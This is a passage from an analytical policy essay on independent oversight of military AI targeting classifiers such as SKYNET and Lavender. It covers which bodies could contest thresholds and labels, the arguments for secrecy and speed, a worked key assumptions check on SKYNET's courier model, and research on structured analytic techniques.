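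A force could keep the work divided but make one named officer responsible for the final number of wrong names. Any change to the definition, the threshold, the corroboration rule or the rules for adding people to a tracking list would need the officer's approval, and he would have to recalculate the number with every other change included. He would also need some protection from the people demanding more targets, who could otherwise press him to accept more wrong names.

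## Who could contest these choices independently

An officer who is accountable for the number of wrong names on a list is still checking his own decisions. Someone outside his chain of command has to be able to find a mistake and get it corrected while the list is in use. In the village example, that person would need to know that the threshold is 70, work out that two of the four people above it aren't members, and get the threshold changed before the force attacks the taxi driver.

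### What a challenger needs

Nobody can do this without meeting five conditions:

1. Access: the challenger can see the labels, features, threshold and test results, and the record of changes to them, as well as individual files.
2. Skill: the challenger can rerun the tests and knows the difference between a false positive rate and the share of a list that is wrong.
3. Independence: nobody who needs more targets can dismiss, promote or overrule the challenger.
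4. Timing: the challenge comes before the force uses a setting, or early enough to affect the next list.
5. Power: the challenger can stop the system or change a setting, or can refer the matter to someone who must act on it.

Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another. A lawyer who sits in the targeting room every night would still have approved SKYNET's list if they thought a 0.18 per cent false alarm rate made it accurate. Andersin concludes that commanders need better technical knowledge of these systems and enough time to verify the systems' recommendations. Anyone reviewing the commanders needs both too. Two bodies can meet the conditions between them, but only if one has to act on the other's findings.

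Access also depends on the force's own records. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI. If that is right, the Pentagon could not have shown even a fully cleared reviewer which threshold was used for those strikes.

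### Dissent inside Unit 8200

Analysts who work with a classifier every day have access and are there at the right time. The Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald describes what happened to some who had doubts about the Israeli systems.

Two former senior military leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found that some of the tools for processing Arabic failed to recognise key slang words and phrases. Another person said Hamas operatives often used "batikh", the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish their conversations from those about fruit. A classifier that counted such conversations as a sign of membership would give a greengrocer a high score. An Arabic speaker would notice the mistake quickly, but Unit 8200 was cutting its Arabic specialists. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technical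 jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier.

The audit shows that people inside the military could test a tool and report bad results. The Post doesn't identify the auditors or say whether anyone corrected the tools. It is unknown whether Lavender used the tools' output.

Commanders would also have struggled to act on the audit, because the reports they received did not mark which findings came from algorithms. Suppose a daily report contains ten findings from a tool that is wrong three times in ten, and ten from analysts who are wrong once in ten. If the report marks the tool's findings, a commander can have those ten rechecked and expect to catch three of the four errors. Without the marks, he has to have all 20 rechecked to catch the same three.

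Two of the former leaders said the emphasis on technology had eroded the unit's "culture of warning", which let even junior analysts bypass their immediate bosses and brief top commanders. An experienced analyst who had obtained Hamas's plans for breaking through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Three people said the reorganisation also removed several leaders whose superiors considered them resistant to AI.

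Some of these critics may have lost influence in the reorganisation, and the failure to foresee the October attack had other causes. The analyst was warning of an attack, not of a wrongly nominated civilian. But someone who notices that a classifier is nominating firefighters needs the same way to reach someone with authority.

A soldier who spoke to the Post had found a bad assumption in another tool. His unit had to estimate how many civilians remained around 50 buildings in northern Gaza by dividing the number of people in a district, counted from mobile phones, by the number who normally lived there. A result of 25 per cent or less produced a green light, and the case could then go to a commander. The soldier pointed out that the count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. If 400 of 1,000 residents had stayed and half of them had a working phone, the formula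 would give 20 per cent and a green light, although the true figure would be 40 per cent. He spoke anonymously because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

The military told the Post it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangers lives. It said that compiling information more effectively makes the process more accurate, and that its tools had minimised harm to civilians. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Blaise Misztal, who runs an American organisation that promotes security cooperation with Israel, recalled that the military had stressed its rigorous checks on targets when it briefed him in 2021. These replies defend the accuracy of the tools and the approval of each target, but don't cover whether reports now mark machine findings or whom an analyst can ask to review a threshold.

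### Devil's advocates and military lawyers

After failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small review department to argue against the prevailing assessment. Its officers can bypass their superiors by sending papers directly to senior decision-makers. But the department belongs to the same intelligence directorate as Unit 8200, can only advise, and usually studies enemies' intentions. Nothing public shows that it has ever examined Lavender's labels or threshold, and it would need data scientists as well as sceptics to do so.

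Military lawyers are closer to the decision. A lawyer had to approve each entry in Israel's older target bank, so an objection could keep a target off it. In Britain, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. But these advisers all examine one proposed target at a time, so they are no more likely than an analyst to discover that a quarter of the names just above the threshold are wrong.

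American military lawyers have no specific rule to enforce about these systems' settings. Lyngaas (2026) writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI to make them. A lawyer who thinks a threshold is too low has to argue from general duties, such as the duty to verify a target. Raising that objection takes some courage if the lawyer's superiors want more strikes. Hegseth's removal of the military's top lawyers, which The Intercept (2026) counts among his cuts to civilian protection, can only make it harder.

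Lawyers can also examine a whole system before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, though American rules require legal reviews of weapons.

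It's debatable whether Article 36 covers a classifier that nominates targets. One can argue that a ranked list is only information and that the weapon is the bomb. But a force that finds most of its targets with such a list has changed how it fights, which can reasonably be called a "method". The second reading better suits the purpose of the review, since a lawful bomb can still hit the wrong houses if the list is wrong.

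Even on that reading, the article doesn't require an outside reviewer or a published result. A system can pass the review at a threshold of 90 and operate at 70 a year later, and the article doesn't specify how large a change requires a new review. Lawyers also need test results. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that established engineering practice must be amended before states can show that AI systems comply with Article 36. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a briefing for talks among states in Geneva, warned that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test and evaluate it.

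### Test offices and inspectors general

Good testing can expose an assumption that nobody thought to question. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). A tester looking for a similar weakness in a classifier that scores people would try it on displaced people or reporters.

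Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, so the people who build a system can't easily hide a bad result. By law, the director must report on a major weapons programme before it goes into full production, but has no power to veto it. The office may never review software that an intelligence agency builds for itself, such as the NSA's SKYNET.

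In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and to stop using contractors. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require. The armed services have their own testers, who could take over some of the testing, but they belong to the organisations that want the systems. Testing a classifier also takes scarce skills, so a smaller office is likely to leave more of this work to the developers.

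Inspectors general work inside a government department but can examine its records and publish what they find. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May that by the September 2025 deadline the Pentagon had fully implemented none of the 11 objectives in its plan to reduce civilian harm, and that it had since stopped funding or lost staff for much of the work. The plan had included independent red teams to help prevent mistaken target identification. The Army ran its first course for them in 2023, then stopped funding the instructors.

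The inspector general recommended a plan to bring the department back into compliance with federal law. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed one. The recommendation remains unresolved because an inspector general can publish a finding but can't order a commander to act on it.

Just Security also reports concern about the office's political independence, since the Trump administration dismissed the previous inspector general and the successor had ties to the administration. But it notes that many of the May findings agree with earlier research by the civilian protection group CIVIC. Also in May, the DoD Inspector General announced an evaluation of US Southern Command's whole targeting process. No public report describes a similar review of a classifier.

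Biden-era U.S. guidance on AI in national security went further on paper. It provided for evaluations by an "independent reviewing authority" and for whistleblower channels, according to Tech Policy Press, which calls the guidance's future uncertain. The guidance also gave agencies broad discretion to waive its safeguards, so an agency under review could sometimes exempt itself.

### Congress and the courts

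Congress has more power than any other American body discussed here because it can summon officials, demand classified documents and withhold money. A group of its members has much less. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). They were in the minority and could not compel an answer. Hegseth later told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That may be true, but the person who approves a target is often not the one who set the threshold.

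Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and Just Security compared them. Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive a ban on some autonomous weapons only if the system makes no more errors than trained human operators. Adam Schiff's calls for tests with a realistic civilian presence, and Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. A reviewer could use these test results and records. But most of the bills don't specify which benchmarks a system must meet or who should judge the results, and Just Security found that they don't fully address AI-assisted target development and nomination.

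The annual defence bills that the two chambers were preparing in July came closer. The Senate version covers military AI used in targeting and would require a review before fielding, tests under realistic conditions and a repository of failures. The House version would extend the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. A classifier that nominates people fits that description, so this would close the gap in the current directive. The chambers usually agree on a final text in December or January, and they could drop either provision before then.

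On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan commission of the House, took evidence on military AI, including the decision-support systems that advise commanders. Its hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. In its notice, the commission asked them to discuss gaps in governance and said that experts disagree about whether existing legal mechanisms are sufficient. Oliverio reported that witnesses at this hearing doubted that human approval is enough.

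The +972 investigation of Lavender was among the documents submitted for the record. But the list includes no serving Pentagon official and no company that supplies targeting software, so nobody there could be expected to explain how a particular threshold was chosen. The commission also has no authority to act on legislation. Six weeks later, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting.

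Courts are more independent of the armed forces, but they can review these choices only if a case goes ahead. Ahmad Zaidan, the reporter whom SKYNET's analysts presented as a high scorer, sued the US government in 2017, arguing that it had put him on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim the next year because only speculation connected a SKYNET score to such a list. Zaidan probably needed the government's evidence to show that it was targeting him, but he had to show that before he could get access to the evidence. The judge let another journalist's claim proceed, then dismissed it in 2019 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence that could harm national security.

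Israel's Supreme Court did not ban targeted killing when it ruled on the policy in 2006, but it required an independent investigation after each attack, including of how precisely the army had identified the target. An investigator who applied that rule to Lavender would have good reason to ask for the score and the threshold, but there is no public record of anyone doing so. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice also raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions, but a judgment could come only long after the attacks.

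### Outsiders and suppliers

Reporters and outside scientists have produced most of what the public knows about these systems. The statistician Patrick Ball criticised SKYNET's tests without needing anyone's permission. But outsiders depend on leaks, which come late. The Intercept published the SKYNET slides three years after the NSA wrote them, and +972 published its Lavender investigation about six months after the army had approved sweeping use of the lists. Andersin also cautions that the reports on Lavender are limited and hard to verify.

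AI companies have the technical skill to contest these choices, and they can refuse to supply a model. In February 2026, Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. Dorsey and her co-author Shoker think the central question is who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. A supplier is also poorly placed to check nominations, because it may know its model well but not see the target list, and it earns money when the force uses its product.

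### How the candidates compare

The first five columns of ratings describe each body's formal position, while the last describes what it is publicly known to have done.

| Body | Access | Skill | Independence | Timing | Power | Known challenge to a classifier's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli review department | Possible | Intelligence, perhaps not statistics | Partial | Before or during use | Advice | None |
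| Military lawyers | Files, perhaps not settings | Law | Weak if leaders can dismiss them | Before a strike | Advice, sometimes approval | None |
| Article 36 review | Depends on the developer | Law, with help from testers | Within the same government | Before adoption | Can find use unlawful | None |
| Pentagon test office | Good for programmes it oversees | Strong, but fewer staff | Separate from developers | Before full production | Report, no veto | None |
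| Pentagon inspector general | Broad | Can bring in experts | In dispute | Usually afterwards | Recommendations | None |
| Congress | Can demand secret documents | Varies | Strong | Usually afterwards | Laws and money | Questions and hearings only |
| Courts | Limited by secrecy | Can hear experts | Strong | Usually afterwards | Binding orders | Zaidan's claim, dismissed |
| Scientists and reporters | Leaks | Strong | Strong | Months or years later | Publicity | Public criticism of SKYNET and Lavender |
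| Suppliers | Own model, not its targets | Strong | Have a financial interest | Before or during use | Can refuse to supply | Dispute over contract terms only |

Because much of this work is secret, "none" means that no public evidence exists. Apart from the suppliers, who can't see the target list, the bodies that could act in time all belong to the government whose forces use the system. Congress could remedy this without creating a new institution. It could give the test office authority over target-nominating software and bar commanders from using any setting the office had failed, but the office would also need its staff back.

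### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have a serious reason to hide what their classifiers look for, because an armed group that finds out can change its behaviour. In the city described earlier, 50 members of an armed group and 495 other people regularly stay away overnight, so about 9 per cent of those who show this sign are members. If the group learns that analysts count overnight trips, and 40 of the 50 stop making them, only about 2 per cent of those who still show the sign are members. The disclosure would help the group and make the remaining suspects more likely to be innocent.

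A force can disclose some facts without helping anyone evade targeting. A member of an armed group who reads that the threshold is 70 can't calculate his own score. He learns even less from the error rate, the date of the last test or the name of the officer who approved a change. The broad features may not be very secret either, since the commander of Unit 8200 put several examples in a book. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* similarly accepts that operational details need protection, but recommends that states be clearer about how they test and monitor these systems, and keep records that support independent review.

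Reviewers with security clearance can examine the features and weights without publishing them. The inspector general's report on civilian harm is public, with its sensitive passages blacked out. Senator Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about certain systems if immediate disclosure could endanger national security.

A force may object that every cleared reviewer could leak secrets, and SKYNET's slides did become public through a leak. But Israel's target centre had about 300 soldiers early in the war, so five reviewers would add less than 2 per cent to the number of people with inside knowledge. A harder problem is that the public can't tell whether secret reviewers are doing their job. The reviewers could at least publish how many settings they examined, how many they rejected and whether commanders complied.

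### The case for speed

A fighter can move house, and may kill someone, while a committee discusses whether to nominate him as a target. War on the Rocks argues that armies can't get the full advantage of AI-enabled targeting while keeping their present form of human oversight, because they designed their reviews for a slower pace. If an independent body had to approve every target, it would either delay urgent strikes or start approving targets without reading the files.

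The body could review the rules that produce nominations instead of every target. A force may nominate 1,000 people in a day using one threshold and one corroboration rule. If Lavender's threshold changed as often as B., the Israeli officer, suggested, reviewers might have had to work every day. Even then, they would have had one new setting to examine rather than all the new names that depended on it.

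The system can also keep running at the old threshold while a proposed change is reviewed. Suppose a lower threshold would nominate another 200 people, 110 of them fighters. A one-day review delays the nomination of those 110 by a day and gives someone a chance to discover that the other 90 are not fighters. The review needn't delay an attack on a crew seen loading a rocket launcher, because the evidence against the crew doesn't depend on a score.

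This argument is weaker for platforms such as Maven, which have too many settings for anyone to examine one by one. Reviewers would have to test samples of the nominations instead, and some mistakes would reach commanders before reviewers caught them.

War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a live red team to test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Such a program could keep up with the targeting system and might well notice that a building has a football pitch. But a second model trained on the same labels would confirm many of the first one's mistakes, and someone would have to set the score at which it flags a recommendation. The article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saves. It also insists that these systems remain auditable so that investigators can reconstruct mistakes, as they did after an erroneous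 American strike in Kabul in 2021.

The most dangerous changes are likely to come at the start of a war, when commanders have the least patience for review. A force could let a commander change a setting immediately, but the change would expire after three days unless an independent reviewer confirmed it. An outside reviewer could have examined Lavender's labels and threshold during the Israeli army's own check in October 2023, without delaying the army's approval of the lists.

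## Carrying out the check on a real classifier

Reviewers with access to a classifier still need a definite claim to examine. SKYNET is a good practice case because its analysts ended the slides that The Intercept published with a written judgement that preliminary results suggested they were "on the right track". No public record shows that anyone at the NSA ran a key assumptions check on that judgement. Any such check must therefore be reconstructed from the slides, and the agency may hold evidence that would change some of the verdicts.

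### What "on the right track" has to mean

The check begins with a written judgement that could turn out to be wrong. "On the right track" is too vague, since almost any result is compatible with it. To write a more specific judgement, the team has to ask what the agency wants to do with the scores. If analysts only want to know whose file to open next, the judgement might be "At least one in ten of the 500 highest scorers is a courier." One in ten is an invented figure, and the agency would have to choose its own by comparing the time wasted on a useless file with the value of finding a courier. A target list would need a far stronger claim, that the person using each of these phones is a courier, and the analysts never made that claim.

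The table lists eight premises behind the weaker judgement. The cut-off is the score at which the better model missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.008 per cent of other phones.

| Premise | Evidence in the slides | Verdict | Test that would settle it | Result that should suspend use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven phone and SIM pairs belonged to couriers | Someone outside the team supplied them | Unsupported | Trace each pair to a source other than phone records | Two or more pairs have no such source |
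| The numbers added from reports about couriers belonged to couriers | The false alarm rate fell from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent | Unsupported | Have two reviewers read the reports behind 100 of the numbers | Fewer than 70 belonged to couriers |
| Hardly any of the 100,000 random selectors belonged to couriers | None, but couriers are rare | Supported | Investigate the 20 that score highest | More than five belonged to couriers |
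| The features separate couriers from other people who travel for work | Couriers used more cells than typical users, and their phones mostly grouped together | Unsupported | Score 300 reporters, drivers and traders | Three or more score above the cut-off |
| The agency knows who uses each phone | "PROB" in front of Zaidan's name | Unsupported | Identify the users of 100 high-scoring phones from separate evidence | More than five names are wrong |
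| Results on seven couriers predict results on others | The analysts held out each pair in turn | Supported with caveats | Score 20 couriers from other networks, identified later | Five or fewer score above the cut-off |
| High scorers are worth investigating | The agency was already watching 21 of the top 500 | Supported with caveats | Investigate a random 100 of the other 479 | Four or fewer are couriers |
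| Pakistan had enough couriers for the list to be useful | None | Unsupported | Estimate their number from captured documents | Fewer than 100 |

A premise is "unsupported" if the slides don't contain adequate evidence for it. It may still be true, and all seven pairs may well have belonged to couriers. A short wiki guide, *Key Assumptions Check*, sorts assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. "Supported with caveats" is a more useful middle category than "uncertain" because the team then has to write the caveat down.

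The lower false alarm rate is weaker support for the phone numbers from intelligence reports than it seems. Analysts chose those numbers partly by travel, so lorry drivers' numbers chosen the same way might have lowered the rate too. The only way to find out whose numbers they were is to check the reports.

For the features, the analysts grouped phones by their similarity on all 80 measures and found that the couriers' phones "mostly stay together". This is evidence that couriers resemble one another, but other people may resemble them too. The analysts' first detector scored phones by their closeness to the average courier. In early experiments, its equal error rate (the value at which the miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same) was 10 to 20 per cent. It did much worse against phones that had stayed in the region. The later model did far better, but the slides give no results by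 occupation, and the man the analysts chose to present was a reporter.

The better verdict on the held-out courier test is justified, but the test has another weakness besides its small sample and single network. The analysts tried several models on the same seven pairs. At a 50 per cent miss rate, versions of the first detector had false alarm rates of 20 and 43 per cent, against 0.18 per cent for the model that replaced it. If a team picks its best model and reports its result on the same few cases, part of that result is luck. A hundredfold improvement is unlikely to be all luck, but the agency would need to test the model on new couriers to find out how much of it was real.

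The analysts called the number of watched selectors near the top "hopefully indicative" of good performance outside the test. Watched selectors made up six of the top 100 (6 per cent) and 15 of the next 400 (just under 4 per cent). This adds a little more support, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence.

### Where the limits come from

The team has to fix the limits in the last column before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to move them. Two of the limits are set so that a system that meets the standard will fail the test only about 2 per cent of the time. If one in ten of the unwatched high scorers is a courier, a random sample of 100 of them has a 2 per cent chance of including four or fewer couriers. If the model finds half of all couriers, it has a 2 per cent chance of finding five or fewer out of 20.

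With a limit this lenient, some bad systems also pass. If only one in 20 high scorers were a courier, a sample of 100 would include five or more about 56 per cent of the time, and the list would pass. To catch such a system, the agency would have to investigate more of the 479, perhaps all of them.

If Pakistan had fewer than 100 couriers and the model found half of them, the top 500 names could not include 50 couriers. If analysts instead used everyone above the cut-off, the list would include about 4,400 wrong names, and Pakistan would need nearly 1,000 couriers for one name in ten to be right.

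The analysts had enough evidence to justify continuing their research and having someone open a random sample of the files. The sample would also have shown who used the phones and how many of them were couriers. The analysts had no basis for passing the ranking on as a list of couriers, and the slides don't show that they did.

### Which premises to test first

Eight tests take time, so the team should start with the premises that matter most. It can find them by making each premise false in a copy of the system and comparing the new top 500 with the old one. For example, it can leave out one pair at a time, retrain the model and count the names that change to see how much depends on a single courier. The slides allow one rough estimate of this kind. When the analysts added the numbers from reports, the watched selectors in the top 500 rose from five to 21, so at least 16 of the 500 names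 changed.

But some premises can be false without changing any of the names on the list. In this invented example, the agency expects 50 of the 500 people named to be couriers. If Pakistan had half as many couriers as the agency believed, the software would still produce the same 500 names, but only 25 would be couriers. The team therefore also needs to count how many fewer couriers the list would contain than expected.

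| If this is true instead | Names that change | Shortfall in couriers | Chance that it is true | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven pairs wasn't a courier's | 60 | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Half of the added numbers weren't couriers' | 280 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Ten random selectors were couriers' | 5 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| One phone in ten has a different user | 0 | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| Pakistan had half as many couriers | 0 | 25 | 40% | 10 |

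A team that looked only at the names would rank the number of couriers last, although an error in it could do the most damage. Multiplying the shortfall by the chance that it occurs gives the number of couriers the same rank as the added numbers. The team should probably begin with the added numbers, because two people can read the reports behind 100 of them in a few days, while a decent estimate of how many couriers a secret network employs could take months.

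The chances in the fourth column are guesses, so the team should repeat the ranking with higher and lower ones. If the team puts the chance that there are half as many couriers at 10 per cent, the expected shortfall drops from 10 to 2.5, and the team can leave that question until later.

### When two premises fail together

Testing premises one at a time can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a force scans a million phones for couriers, using a model that finds half of the couriers. If every training label is right, the model also nominates 100 people who aren't couriers. If some of the phones labelled as belonging to couriers belong to traders, the model learns to flag traders too, and every 10 per cent of courier labels that are wrong adds another 100 wrong names. The table shows the precision of the list.

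| Share of courier labels that are wrong | 1,000 couriers | 400 couriers | 100 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 63% | 40% | 14% |

The force believes that there are 1,000 couriers and that its labels are right, and it has decided to suspend the system if precision falls below 60 per cent. One analyst tests the labels and finds that 20 per cent are wrong. Still assuming 1,000 couriers, the analyst calculates a precision of 63 per cent, so the system passes. A colleague finds that there are only 400 couriers, assumes that the labels are right and calculates 67 per cent, which is also a pass. Together, the two errors reduce precision to 40 per cent, so most of the people on the list aren't couriers.

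Errors in two premises can multiply each other's effects. The force expects 0.2 wrong names per courier. Bad labels triple that figure, and having 400 couriers instead of 1,000 multiplies it by 2.5, so together they multiply it by 7.5, to 1.5 wrong names per courier. The relation between wrong labels and wrong names won't be linear, and the team would have to measure it by planting errors in the labels and retraining the model. It should then test the worst plausible pairs of values for its highest-ranked premises.

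### A check that has to be repeated

The force has to repeat the check whenever the data, the threshold or the battlefield changes, because the classifier keeps producing names and each new list depends on assumptions that may no longer hold. For a written assessment, one check before publication may be enough, since the text stays the same after analysts finish it.

The team needn't repeat every test each time. When new training examples are added, it should recheck the labels and run another trial on held-out couriers. When the threshold is lowered, it should sample the added names. An evacuation or a phone network failure may make ordinary people look like couriers, so the team should then score reporters and drivers again. If the force has captured many of the people it was looking for, the team should recalculate precision with the lower base rate.

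Staff will miss some of these changes or be too busy to report them, so the force also needs numerical triggers that software can monitor. One is the number of phones above the cut-off, which was about 4,400 in SKYNET's case. Chance alone would move that count by only about 130 in either direction. A rise to 5,300 without any change to the threshold would mean that something about the population or the data had changed, and software could detect the rise without anyone knowing who the couriers were. A steady count is less informative, because reporters could replace couriers one for one.

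Triggers also produce false alarms. If a reliable system has a 2 per cent chance of failing a test and the force runs the test every month, the chance of at least one failure in two years is about 40 per cent. Commanders who see the system suspended unnecessarily will soon want to ignore the trigger. After a first failure, it's better for the force to stop new nominations and test a second, larger sample, then withdraw the system if it fails again.

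Disagreements also need a deadline for a reply. An analyst on the SKYNET team might have written: "Our best example works for Al Jazeera. How many of the other 499 are reporters?" In a written assessment, the editor could print that as a dissenting view and let readers decide, but the officer responsible for a classifier should have to answer within a few days, with a count or a test result rather than an assurance that the question had been considered. If no such answer came by the deadline, the system would stop nominating people until one did.

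### Whether such checks improve judgement

No public experiment appears to have tested whether a key assumptions check makes analysts more accurate. Most of the research on structured techniques concerns other methods.

RAND researchers read 63 papers that American intelligence agencies published in 2013 and 2014. Only 18 visibly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. One CIA paper rested largely on a key assumptions check. Its writers identified four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgement, looked for evidence on both sides, considered what would follow if each was wrong, and recorded their confidence and the dissenting views. The researchers thought the paper effective but better suited to specialists than to a senior official who wants one answer. Across the sample, papers that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes.

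The researchers didn't measure whether those papers were more accurate. They also knew which papers had used a technique, and better analysts may be more willing to use one. All 18 papers concerned what RAND calls mysteries, such as how a country's politics might develop. Whether a man carries messages for al-Qaeda is a puzzle, in RAND's terms, because the question already has an answer. RAND suggested testing techniques on puzzles whose answers later became known. Old target nominations would suit that purpose well, if a force would release them to researchers.

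Earlier experiments had mixed results, according to RAND's summary. In a study published in 2000, military analysts who used a structured method to test hypotheses were much more accurate in one of two trials and hardly different in the other. A 2004 experiment tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. The method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

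*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015) evaluated 12 core techniques. From a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, Coulthart found moderate to strong evidence for three: analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. The key assumptions check wasn't among them, but two of his broader conclusions are useful to anyone running one. People were less creative when they worked face to face, so team members should list assumptions separately before they meet. Conflict tended to improve analysis, so they shouldn't be too quick to agree. An experiment with 21 graduate students confirmed the result on creativity but not the one on conflict.

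Taken together, experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses have found little or no benefit to judgement, and some signs of harm. In one of them, Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or to work without it.

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and colleagues (2018) raised two objections to the reasoning behind the techniques. The first is that biases come in opposite pairs, so analysts who hear only warnings against overconfidence may become underconfident. A team that hunts only for false positives could likewise start rejecting sound labels, and the force would then miss real couriers. The second is that a technique leaves many steps to the user's discretion, so it can add noise, meaning differences between analysts who look at the same evidence, while appearing to standardise the work.

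A force can measure that noise by giving the same classifier to two teams that don't communicate. If the teams agreed on only four of the eight verdicts, whether SKYNET passed would depend heavily on which team the agency asked. Numerical limits should help, because teams counting couriers in the same 100 files have less room to differ than teams judging whether a premise is "well supported".

Very little of this research concerns targeting. The nearest experiment, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023), dealt with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which means collecting information for military operations. Participants used a method for defining analytical questions, and the results suggest that it helped them find important information they might have missed and give more accurate answers. That is encouraging, but defining a question is a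 different task from deciding whether a training label is right. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that explicit assumptions help a commander judge how robust an assessment is. He is probably right, but a commander who understands the assumptions behind a target list may still be given the wrong names.

There is even less evidence on AI-assisted checks. The longer online guide also called *Key Assumptions Check* describes an informal trial from 2025, in which Scott Roberts gave GPT-4 a finished report on North Korean computer workers and asked it to list the report's assumptions. It produced about 30, "of varying quality". Because he had to feed it the text in pieces, it often missed evidence in other parts of the report. Newer models can read a whole report of that kind at once, so they may not have this problem. Nobody measured whether the list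 improved anyone's judgement. The West Point experiment of May 2025 involved target identification, but it tested how cadets respond to advice and didn't have them list their assumptions.

The case for carrying out the check on a classifier therefore rests mainly on the tests it produces. If two reviewers trace 100 labels to their sources and find that 40 are wrong, that finding is useful whether or not structured techniques improve analysis in general. The evidence for the discussion that leads to the tests is much weaker, and a force should drop any part of it that never produces a test.

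### The check as a form to fill in

Busy staff can write "supported" eight times without checking anything. RAND warns that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become "mechanical processes or box-checking exercises". Almost everyone its researchers interviewed said that many analysts consider the techniques too time-consuming. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at an American agency and found that one in three never used them. Training and whether analysts thought the techniques were worth using made a significant difference, but time pressure did not. If the same is true of targeting staff, giving them more time won't be enough.

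Following an official standard doesn't guarantee that a check works. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, an empirical study of the criteria that American intelligence agencies use to judge analysis, says that without explicit testing, the effectiveness of those criteria "remains a potentially perilous assumption". The effectiveness of any standard for checking classifiers is also an assumption until it is tested.

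A force can test its checks by occasionally giving the team a copy of the model with a planted fault, such as 50 lorry drivers labelled as couriers. A team that reads the files will find the mislabelled drivers. If the team passes four out of five faulty copies, its approval of the real system is very weak evidence that the system is sound. The force should also count how often a check has changed a label, a threshold or a decision. If forty checks in a row change nothing, the team probably isn't examining the system properly, although the system might be excellent.

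### Blind spots that the whole team shares

People from one unit tend to take the same things for granted. If everyone on the SKYNET team thought frequent travel was suspicious, nobody would have listed that as an assumption. The wiki guide recommends including outsiders. A Pakistani lorry driver would have spotted the problem sooner than another signals analyst, and although the agency could hardly have invited one, it could have asked someone who had lived in Pakistan.

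Two teams working separately can estimate how many premises they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 12 premises and the other lists ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's premises, so its ten are probably about half of all the premises there are, for a total of about 20. Together the teams have listed 16, so about four are missing. This works only if the lists are independent. Two teams with the same training will overlap more, which makes the estimate too low. The danger is greatest when their lists are almost identical, because the estimate of missing premises will be close to zero.

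Random samples offer better protection because they don't depend on anyone thinking of the right assumption beforehand. An investigator who checks 100 randomly chosen files against evidence other than phone records and finds 30 lorry drivers has discovered a false premise that neither team wrote down.

### Approval for a system that shouldn't exist

Some critics think it is wrong to nominate people for killing because they resemble someone else, however accurate the list is. They consider a key assumptions check worse than useless because it helps make the practice respectable.

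Some evidence supports this fear. According to the Lavender sources, officers stopped examining names properly once the army had approved the lists based on a manual check. If they are right, passing the check led directly to less scrutiny. RAND also cites research in which devil's advocacy sometimes left people more confident in the view they already preferred.

A defender of the check can reply that a force that skips it may still use the system, and know less about whom it is killing. That is a good argument for testing a classifier already in use but a poor one for adopting a classifier, since a force that hasn't bought the system can still choose not to.

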